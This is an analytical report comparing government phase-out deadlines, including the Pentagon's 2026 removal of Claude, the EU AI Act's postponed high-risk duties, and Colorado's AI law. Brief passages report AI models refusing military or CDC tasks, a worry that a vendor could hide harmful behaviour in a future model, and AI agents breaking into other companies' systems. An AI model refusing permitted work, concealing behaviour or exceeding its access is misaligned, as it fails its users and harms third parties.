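Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed both department-wide memos. Each gave units 180 days from its own date to remove Claude. The second was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. A week before the second memo, a federal judge had blocked the designation under one law, without requiring the department to keep using Claude. Davies probably reissued the order so that it would not rest on the designation, and the 27-day extension of the deadline looks like a side effect.

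Davies allowed exemptions, but only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", as Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. A unit had to be doing critical national security work for which no workable alternative existed, and had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, which only Davies could approve. She also told officials to prioritise removing Claude from the most important systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, even though these systems had the best case for an exemption.

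Contractors had to comply too. Hegseth had barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the department later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. Under the March memo, contracting officers had 30 days to notify companies, which then had to certify by the deadline that they had complied. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to find and report every use of Anthropic's products, and until 1 September to remove them. It set the September date four weeks before the department's deadline to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

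Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, describes a confusing process in which different offices sent different forms with different deadlines. Some were tick-box letters, including one so badly drafted that a company could arguably tick either box. Others were long questionnaires about the company's suppliers and future plans. Main contractors then wrote their own versions for subcontractors. Many questionnaires cited the law against false statements to the government, so a careless answer carried a legal risk.

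The reported terms included no compensation. Mayer Brown advised companies to record the extra labour and delay, because these might support a claim for a higher contract price.

### Had Maven already switched?

Progress was hard to judge from outside. In early June, with more than half of the original six months gone, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). His estimate did not cover what contractors used in their own offices.

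Michael also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Maven, which Palantir built, uses large amounts of classified data to suggest and rank targets. It was the best-known military use of Claude. A retired admiral told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day with the help of AI.

On 5 October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, and that it had used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence. According to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), a Russian-language account of the BBC's story, the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude had been in active use for analysis only the week before.

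If Claude was still in use in Maven at the end of September, Michael's claim was wrong or incomplete. His timeline already left little time for the change, because the department was testing replacements in June and "months ago" in September can hardly mean later than July. He may have meant that most of Maven's users had moved while a few teams kept Claude until the end of September. He also had a reason to make the change look easy. But some of the BBC's sources had left the military and may not have known the current situation.

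The week the sources described ran from 28 September to 4 October, and the department's revised deadline fell on the Tuesday, so Claude's last use may have come just before or just after it. The mandate slipped by about a month from Hegseth's original date.

### What made the switch quick, and what held it up

Seven months is still fast for replacing a system in wartime use. Rival companies already sold models that could do similar work, and OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. (OpenAI accepted the department's terms at first, then added limits on surveillance after criticism inside and outside the company.)

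The change also took place in software. A program such as Maven sends text to a model and uses the reply, so engineers can switch it to a different model remotely, whereas carriers replacing Huawei equipment needed a crew at every tower. The engineers still have to rewrite instructions and check the new model's answers, but the department had some practice at this. Each new version of Claude replaces the old one completely, so the department and its cloud providers test it before use.

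Some defence technology companies did not wait for the forms and began dropping Claude soon after Hegseth's announcement, according to Capital Brief. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The threat was credible because the Pentagon was these companies' customer and could punish them by buying from someone else. It did not have to prove a violation in court or bankrupt anyone, unlike with the deadlines for railways and rural carriers.

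Dependence on one supplier slowed the department down. In March, Anthropic was the only company whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified systems. Michael later called this a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any single model might fall behind its rivals. Security approval also takes time. Anthropic had spent 18 months being vetted for its Top Secret clearance, and its products needed separate approval for government cloud systems. Rivals reached classified systems well under 18 months after February, so they had probably started earlier or gone through a faster process.

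Contractors had trouble even finding where their software used Claude. Software companies buy services from one another, so a firm may not know that a tool it uses sends requests to Anthropic. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer, told Alper that companies might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

Much of the delay was administrative. Davies signed her second memo on 2 April, but the Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. The laboratory's notice followed on 9 July, after 98 of the 180 days had passed. A contractor that first learned of the requirement from that notice had 23 days to search its systems and another month to remove what it found, though some contractors had received earlier warnings.

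It is unclear whether the replacements work as well as Claude. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's model, "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. But the official blamed the department's platform, which cannot run AI agents or connect to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

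### Two courts and two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under the 2010 law on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, the day Hegseth's original six months ran out. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising the government, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had not met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

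Part of Lin's reasoning was technical. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or stop a model once the department was running it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future version. Lin replied that the department tests every version before use, and that nothing in its record explained why those tests would miss such behaviour. She also noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

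Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical tool keeps control over lawful uses of it. The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to that concern. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the other law, which covers federal purchasing generally, and on 25 September it upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

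Katsas's concern differs slightly from the one Lin dismissed. A model can refuse a task because of how its maker trained it, even if the maker cannot access it afterwards. The Centers for Disease Control encountered such refusals in 2025, although it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Testing should reveal many of these refusals in advance, but probably not every one that could come up in a war.

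On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the designation remains in force for defence contracts.

The lawsuits had little effect on the department's deadline. Lin's orders left it free to choose another supplier, so a unit that delayed in the hope of a court victory would have gained nothing. The lawsuits had more effect elsewhere in government. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that after the March injunction, the agency that buys technology for the civilian government made Claude available again, and the Federal Communications Commission signed orders for it in May and July. It also cites reports that the National Security Agency, which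 is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the rest of the department was removing Claude.

### The June withdrawal

In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models at the time, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

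Hegseth's order took seven months to carry out, while the June order took effect almost at once, mainly because of who had to act. The Pentagon ran Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach, so thousands of users and contractors each had to find and remove it. The June order required only one company to act, and that company could cut off its customers itself, so nobody had to fill in a certificate or search a supplier's software.

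But Fable 5's customers had no time to prepare. The Pentagon's analysts kept Claude while engineers tested replacements, whereas a business that had built a product on Fable 5 had to find another model immediately or wait for an unknown period, which turned out to be 19 days. An order to the supplier is therefore much easier to enforce, but it is much harsher on users unless the government sets a later date.

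Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second model tested and ready, which is what Michael now wants for the military. This costs money, because every new version of each model needs its own checks. A second model also helps only if the government's order targets one company. If the government withdrew every model above a certain level of ability, a customer with three approved suppliers could lose all three at once.

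## The staged dates of the EU AI Act

The Pentagon's order gave the whole department about six months to remove one company's model. The European Union's AI Act, which covers companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in 27 countries, sets different starting dates for its rules. Bans on eight uses of AI took effect on schedule in February 2025. The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027 but have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

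### The calendar before and after

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the 2024 plan, under which the last main rules would have applied by August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the dates.

| Rule | Date set in 2024 | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
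| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated images, sound and text | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
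| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Older AI in large EU databases | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

In March 2026, members of the European Parliament replaced the Commission's proposed conditional dates with fixed ones for predictability, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. President Obama had also signed the delay to the American television switch six days before its deadline. Companies had known since November 2025 that the date might move, but until the last week the law still required them to be ready by August.

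### Why the bans started on time

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists banned practices, including some kinds of social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass collection of images from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases. An employer that used software to read its employees' emotions could comply by switching it off, without needing a test method or an outside inspector.

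Probably few large companies earned much from the banned practices, so few had a strong reason to lobby for more time. The bans also took effect nine months before the Commission proposed any changes to the Act.

For their first 18 months as law, however, the bans had no working system to enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2025, while an official review published by the Council of the EU dates it to 2 August 2026. The sources probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties applied from the earlier date, but most of its rules on how authorities supervise the market applied only from the later one.

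In September 2026 Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections under the bans, in industries including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). No authority appears to have announced a fine under the 2025 bans by early December 2026. The bans took effect on schedule, but there is little evidence about how many companies had used the banned systems or whether they stopped.

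### Duties that needed standards

A company can keep selling a high-risk system if it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and documentation. For example, the Act requires software that sorts job applications to be suitably accurate and its training data to be checked for bias, but it sets no maximum error rate and no method for measuring bias.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. They are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. A company can comply without them, but it then has to work out its own tests and persuade the authorities that those tests are good enough.

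The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish them by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission gave them only two more months, and they missed the new deadline too. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

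The final text of the Act appeared in July 2024, more than a year after the Commission made its request, so the drafters had only about nine months to match their work to the finished law.

For some products, the lack of standards also ruled out self-assessment, the easiest way to comply. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed the harmonised standards for that product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise it needs an outside inspector, known as a notified body, which a national authority must first approve for AI work.

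Many of those authorities did not exist yet. Member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 in March 2026. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without getting onto the list. The amendment eases the problem by letting inspectors who already certify other products also assess AI for 18 months.

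In the amending regulation, the European Union attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards, setting up authorities, and issuing "common specifications" and other guidance. The Commission can write common specifications itself when standards are missing, so it was responsible for some of the delay.

The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, show that a rule can start without standards. They applied on time in August 2025, although by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for them. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, a practical guide that does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following standards. This was probably easier to arrange because few companies make such models and one authority, the Commission's AI Office, supervises them all. High-risk systems,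 by contrast, range from exam-scoring software to surgical robots, and 27 countries share most of the supervision.

Even with the postponement, companies selling systems for the listed areas will have less time to apply the standards than originally planned. They would have had 15 months if the standards had been ready at the end of April 2025. To have 15 months before the new date of 2 December 2027, they would have needed every standard by early September 2026, and none had appeared by then.

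### Systems already on the market

Lawmakers exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the cut-off in the 2024 text was 2 August 2026. The amendment ties the cut-off to the new start dates, which delays it by at least 16 months. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 would have had to comply under the original law, but now it may never have to.

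The amendment also settles what counts as already on the market. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off, it can keep selling other units of the same type and model afterwards. This is more generous than the hypothetical ban on selling gas boilers, under which the number of exempt boilers could only fall. The number of exempt AI systems can grow for as long as customers want the old design.

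If one company launches its hiring tool on 1 December 2027 and a rival launches a similar one two weeks later, the rival has to meet every requirement, but the first company doesn't have to meet any unless it redesigns its product. The first company therefore has a reason to hurry the launch and then avoid improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer or more accurate. Avoiding improvements is a serious disadvantage in software, where customers expect regular updates, so most exemptions may not last long. How long they last depends largely on how big an update has to be before authorities treat it as a significant change.

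Systems intended for public authorities get a temporary exemption. Those already on the market when the duties begin must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed. The amendment delayed the start of the duties but kept that deadline. Suppliers and users of existing systems in the listed areas therefore have two years and eight months after the duties begin, instead of the four years in the 2024 calendar, but the work is no more urgent than before. The change helps a benefits office that buys a newly launched system in early 2027, because the system now has until 2030 to comply. Under the 2024 calendar, it would have had to comply from the start.

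AI that is part of certain large EU databases has even longer, until 31 December 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). None of these arrangements protects a banned practice, however old the system is.

### The ban on nudification apps

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned nudification apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. It covers sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and child sexual abuse material.

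Nobody may market a system built for this purpose. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can easily and repeatedly produce such material with it, without major technical changes, and its maker has not added adequate safeguards. Users break the rule only if they use a system to make the banned material. The ban does not cover edits that neither expose more of someone's body nor change what a sexual image shows.

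The developer of a dedicated nudification app can comply with this ban as simply as with the earlier ones, by withdrawing the app. The maker of a general image generator is in a position closer to that of a high-risk provider, because it has to judge which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". The Commission's guidelines on this were still a draft when the ban began, and the Commission is accepting comments on them until 8 January 2027. Lawmakers were willing to start this rule without finished guidance, perhaps because the harm was obvious and few people would defend the apps.

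Many developers of such apps may be small or outside Europe, and therefore hard to fine. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services (European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). It asked under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that regulates online platforms. Pressing four large services is likely to work faster than pursuing each developer, much as the American government's June order against Fable 5 worked quickly because only one company had to act.

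### Fines and relief for small firms

A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the same limits for makers of general-purpose models. The AI Office has been able to fine these makers since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began.

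Three kinds of authority share enforcement. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use. The AI Office covers systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It also covers systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

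The amendment gave the AI Office detailed powers over those systems. The AI Office can inspect a company's offices, demand access to a system, and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, that is up to €500,000 a day.

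The Act's first large test seems to involve general-purpose models rather than the bans. In October 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on an AI Office investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

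Small firms get no extra time or public money to comply, but their obligations are lighter. They can use a shorter form for technical documentation. Most firms with fewer than 250 employees can now also use a simpler version of the required quality management system, which the 2024 law offered only to the very smallest companies. The amendment also extends some of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees.

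Fines are also lower for small firms, whose limit is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A firm with a turnover of €10 million that ignores the high-risk duties risks a fine of up to €300,000, while the maximum for a larger company is at least €15 million. If compliance cost the small firm €400,000, paying one fine would be cheaper. The greater threat is that an authority could take the product off the market. Small mid-caps now get the lower limit as well, except when they break a ban.

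### Two judgements of the delay

Supporters of the delay argue that companies could not sensibly comply with requirements that were not yet fully defined. A firm that designed its own tests in 2026 might have had to repeat the work once the standards arrived, and a firm in a country without an authority would have had nobody to ask. The amending regulation says that keeping the original date would have significantly increased costs. Michael McNamara, one of the two members of parliament who steered the amendment, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that it was meant to provide legal certainty and preserved the Act's architecture.

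The case against the delay is that it rewarded those who were not ready. A company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing by it, while one that waited kept its money and got another 16 months to launch products under the exemption. Standards bodies and governments missed their own deadlines, and the postponement spared them the consequences. Firms may now reasonably expect another delay.

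Some critics think lawmakers postponed a flawed law instead of rewriting it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk requirements are excessive and that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and only gained Brussels time. That is a little harsh, because the amendment slightly weakened the high-risk rules as well as postponing them. It exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements, though the Commission must write equivalent ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. It also stated that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

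Some delay was hard to avoid by the summer of 2026, at least for the requirements that depended on technical standards, but not all requirements did. For example, some organisations must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, which requires a questionnaire rather than a technical standard. Lawmakers could have started that duty on time, although the assessments would have been less detailed while suppliers had no duty to document their systems.

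The extra time also came without conditions. Congress gave American railways until 2020 only if they bought and installed their equipment first. The EU set interim deadlines in 2027 for the member states and the Commission, but none for companies' high-risk duties. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new AI systems, running by 2 August 2027. The Commission must publish guidelines for regulated products by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring systems after their sale by 2 September 2027. The September date leaves companies three months before the December deadline, half of what Denmark had asked for. The amendment sets no penalty if the Commission is late, and it gives the standards bodies no new deadline. With one standard finished, the December 2027 deadline does not look secure.

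### Colorado's law

In May 2024, Colorado passed a similar law on AI that makes or shapes important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and to assess the systems' impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

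Colorado lawmakers could not agree on changes in the regular session of 2025, so in an August special session they postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to give themselves more time (Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*). In May 2026 they repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027.

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments (IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*). Companies must instead keep records, disclose how their systems work, and respect certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence a decision about a consumer. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act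 With New Framework*. If each affected consumer counted as a separate violation, a company that wrongly handled 1,000 applications could owe $20 million.

Colorado's first delay lasted five months, much less than the EU's, but it did more damage to the original law. Colorado postponed the date to rewrite the duties, while the EU mostly kept its duties and waited for the means to carry them out. Colorado was not waiting for standards bodies or for 27 governments to name authorities, so such dates can move for other reasons. Companies' objections and the governor's doubts were enough there, and pressure to lighten the burden on European business probably contributed to the EU's delay too.

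By early December 2026, Colorado's replacement law was less than four weeks from taking effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes one remaining obstacle, a lawsuit by xAI, the maker of Grok, that could delay the law's start a third time.

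## Why some deadlines held and others did not

Only one of the nine mandates, the CFC phase-out, met its first date in full. The EU met the date for its bans on certain uses of AI, but not the one for high-risk systems. Lead time in the table runs from the day a government adopted or announced a rule or, for the rural carriers, from the month the FCC approved their applications. The table omits the 2035 dates for ending petrol car sales, which have not arrived yet. The percentages in the last column give the delay as a share of the lead time.

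| Mandate | Lead time | First date → actual date | Substitute when the date was set | Who paid | Who was exempt | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, rich countries | 9.5 years | Start of 2000 → start of 1996 | In development | Firms | Inhalers until 2013, some other uses | Trade ban on countries outside the treaty | Met early (−42%) |
| US analogue television | 9.4 years | End of 2006 → 12 June 2009 | No cheap converter | Stations; the state for viewers | Low-power stations until 2021 | Loss of the analogue channel | Slipped (26%) |
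| US train braking | 7.2 years | End of 2015 → 29 December 2020 | No | Railways, with some federal money | Quiet lines, some stations | Daily fine per locomotive | Slipped (69%) |
| California's first electric car quota | About 7 years | 1998 → never | No | Carmakers | Smallest carmakers | Never applied | Abandoned |
| German nuclear power | 11.4 years | End of 2022 → 15 April 2023 | Other power stations | The state, to owners | None | Loss of the right to generate | Slipped (2.5%) |
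| Huawei and ZTE in rural US networks | 2 years | July 2024 → unfinished | Yes | The state, two-fifths at first | Carriers outside the programme | Repayment of all the money | Slipped (over 100%) |
| South Korean AI textbooks | 17 months | March 2025 → never compulsory | Not yet built | Publishers and government | Youngest pupils, some subjects | None reported | Abandoned |
| Claude at the Pentagon | 6 months | 27 August 2026 → about 29 September 2026 | Yes, but not yet on classified systems | The department and contractors | Rare critical work | Loss of contracts | Slipped (18%) |
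| EU high-risk AI, listed areas | 2 years | 2 August 2026 → 2 December 2027, still to come | Technical standards missing | Companies | Systems already on sale | Fines up to 3% of turnover | Slipped (67%) and weakened |

The president signed the train braking law in mid-October 2008 and the deadline was the end of 2015, so the railways had about 86.5 months. They finished at the end of 2020, 60 months late, an overrun of 69%. Claude's removal took 33 days, or 18%, longer than the original 181 days.

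How large a delay looks depends on the starting point. Television viewers got a fixed date for the switch only in early 2006, with three years' notice. The switch then slipped by less than four months, or about 10% of that notice period.

### Substitutes

One explanation is that deadlines hold when a finished product already exists. None existed for the trains, the electric cars or the Korean textbooks when governments set their dates, and all three deadlines were missed. The Pentagon could buy rival models and was about a month late. The rural carriers fit this explanation worst. They could already buy the equipment they needed, yet some have overrun a two-year limit by more than two years. CFCs also fit poorly, because the replacements were still in development when governments agreed on a date and then made it earlier.

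It may matter more whether the substitute is better for the people who have to use it. *Energy technology phase-out* (Kerr and Winskel, 2021), a review for the Scottish government's climate advice centre, compares several changes to home energy. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain and the Netherlands converted their gas networks from manufactured "town gas" to natural gas. The public accepted the change much more readily because the new fuel was less toxic and carried more heat, and because central heating became normal for many households. Smart electricity meters offered households little they could notice and raised worries about privacy. People in Britain, the Netherlands and parts of Australia objected, and some governments made compulsory programmes voluntary.

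Rural telephone customers get much the same signal from a new supplier's radios as from Huawei's, so few of them press a late carrier to finish replacing its equipment. Korean teachers similarly saw little difference between the AI textbooks and the printed ones.

### Small industries

A government can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. Eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and four owned Germany's reactors. California's first quota for zero-emission cars fits this explanation worst, because it bound only seven carmakers and the state still dropped it two years before it was due to start.

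Small industries also find it easier to organise against a rule. Trencher and colleagues found little evidence in the research that a phase-out meets less resistance when it affects fewer sectors. Rules aimed at a single industry often face concentrated and powerful opposition, and several studies describe nuclear, fossil-fuel, farm-chemical and vehicle companies delaying, weakening or derailing such rules. Trencher and colleagues add that political resistance is under-researched.

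Governments could control CFCs by regulating a few producers instead of many users, and some of those producers came to want the rule. Regulating only a few parties therefore seems to help mainly when those parties stand to gain from the rule or cannot refuse it.

### Early money

The television switch and the rural carriers both suggest that funding should arrive before the deadline. Viewers' coupons ran out a month before the switch-off, and Congress postponed it. The carriers had to start work with 39.5% of their costs covered, and most did not finish on time. By contrast, the Multilateral Fund began paying developing countries 19 years before their 2010 deadline for phasing out CFCs, and they met it.

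Germany's reactors are the worst fit for the pattern that deadlines hold when governments provide money early. Eight of them closed in 2011, ten years before the state agreed to pay their owners anything, and the last three closed almost on schedule. Early money probably matters only where complying means spending, as when a carrier has to buy a new network, and an owner can shut down a reactor without buying anything. Even where complying does mean spending, early money may not be enough, since South Korea spent more than 1.2 trillion won on its textbook programme and few pupils used the textbooks.

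### Interim milestones

Interim targets may also explain why some deadlines held. Governments cut CFCs in steps, and the American railway regulator could fine railways for missing yearly hardware totals, years before the final deadline. California's quota again fits the explanation worst. It also had steps, at 2%, 5% and 10%, but CARB abandoned the first two, which had given carmakers an early target to campaign against.

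The EU's staged deadlines did little to prepare companies for the high-risk duties, because the early stages covered different work. Switching off emotion-recognition software in February 2025, for example, did not help an employer document how its hiring software works. Milestones are more useful when each one completes part of the final task.

For home heating, however, Kerr and Winskel recommend long notice and occasional large rule changes instead of many gradual ones. This suits home heating because a household has to replace its boiler all at once, while a railway can equip its locomotives in stages.

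### Producers who gain

DuPont expected a worldwide ban on CFCs to open the European market to its substitutes, and the switch to digital television brought subsidised customers to makers of converter boxes. Rival AI companies likewise took over work that Claude had been doing.

The Korean publishers are the clearest counterexample. They had invested heavily and went to court to keep the mandate, but they could not make pupils log in. A producer that gains from a rule can lobby for it and supply the product, but this helps little if the people who must use the product see no point in it.

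### The cost of enforcing

A simpler pattern fits the nine cases somewhat better than any of the five explanations, none of which covers them all. Deadlines held or nearly held when people could comply mainly by stopping something, as with the reactors and the EU's banned practices, and usually slipped when people first had to build, buy or learn something.

Some deadlines probably held because, as in the example of firms A and B, the government enforces a rule only if the immediate harm to the public is small enough. Germany still had electricity when it shut down its last nuclear plants. If Congress had enforced the original train deadline, commuters might have had no trains.

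Retiring a technology can also do harm. According to Kerr and Winskel, Germany's nuclear exit led to greater use of coal. Japan's rapid shutdown of its reactors after Fukushima raised electricity prices and contributed to a rise in winter deaths. These harms were spread over many people and several years, and few of them would have appeared on the day of a deadline. A deadline can therefore hold because the harm it does is hard to see, so the fact that it held does not show that it was a good one.

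This pattern comes from comparing the nine cases after their outcomes were known, so those cases cannot test it. The American law on TikTok, which was not one of the nine, provides a partial check.

### Users, operators and owners

The American television scheme paid users through coupons. Viewers redeemed about $1.4 billion worth, or roughly 7% of what the airwave auction raised. The money went to the people whose blank screens would have embarrassed Congress, which made the deadline easier to enforce. But the government could not tell who needed help, and many coupons lapsed unused.

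When the government pays operators, such as the rural carriers, for the work itself, meeting the deadline depends on the full amount arriving on time. A carrier that has already started has little protection if the money is late or falls short. Reimbursement also gives operators no reason to hurry once the government has promised to cover everything and tends to grant extensions.

Germany's payment to the nuclear owners settled a legal debt and ended the lawsuits. It did not speed up the closures, because the owners had no power to keep their reactors running. The case for paying owners is therefore mostly about fairness and property rights.

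A government that mainly wants to keep its deadline should probably pay the groups that could force a postponement by being unready, and these may not be the groups that lose the most. The Korean publishers lost heavily and received no compensation, but compensating them would not have saved the mandate.

### Exemptions that end and exemptions that do not

An exemption can end on a stated date, or it can need renewing. If it has neither feature, it tends to continue.

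| Exemption | What limits it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CFC inhalers, US | Regulator reviewed each medicine | Ended in 2013 |
| Methyl bromide on US crops | Countries authorised an amount each year | Ended after 2016 |
| Low-power television, US | No date at first; one from 2011, later moved | Ended in 2021, with a few months more in Alaska |
| Older high-risk AI in EU public bodies | Date in the law, 2 August 2030 | Still running |
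| Methyl bromide for fumigating traded goods | Nothing | Continues |
| Older high-risk AI in EU private firms | Ends only if the design changes significantly | Continues |
| Leaded fuel for small aircraft, US | Nothing until 2024 | Continues |

Growers had to apply again each year for crop exemptions, so an exemption ended if nobody made a convincing case for it. The fumigation exemption continues until somebody persuades the parties to end it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because governments may give open-ended exemptions to the uses that are hardest to replace. Leaded petrol allows a closer comparison, since the same law exempted several uses that then had different outcomes.

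### Leaded petrol on roads, farms and runways

In the late 1960s American leaded petrol typically contained about 2.3 grams of lead a gallon. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first phased limits on the average across all petrol, starting at 1.7 grams by July 1975 and falling to 0.6 by July 1978 (EPA (1973)). The reductions fell behind schedule. EPA suspended enforcement in 1975 and restored it the following year, according to its *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996). The average reached 0.5 grams in 1979.

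Lead use in gasoline fell more slowly than EPA expected. GAO's *EPA's Efforts to Reduce and End the Use of Lead in Gasoline* (1986) reports that refiners used 51.8 billion grams of lead in 1983, about 10% more than the forecast. People were keeping old cars longer, buying more gasoline, and putting leaded fuel into newer cars designed for unleaded.

In 1984 EPA proposed either leaving the market to eliminate the remaining lead in petrol or banning it by about 1995. The agency thought a definite date would give companies a strong incentive to develop alternatives, but it worried that too early a date would leave some owners without one. In March 1985 it suggested a ban from January 1988. It also cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 that July and to 0.1 from January 1986.

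Farmers objected because lead, besides preventing early ignition, cushioned the valves in older engines. Without it, the metal around the valves could wear away. EPA argued that engines needed only 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead per gallon, and that the army and the postal service had switched large fleets to unleaded petrol without significant trouble. But EPA had tested vehicles, not tractors, which often work under heavier loads.

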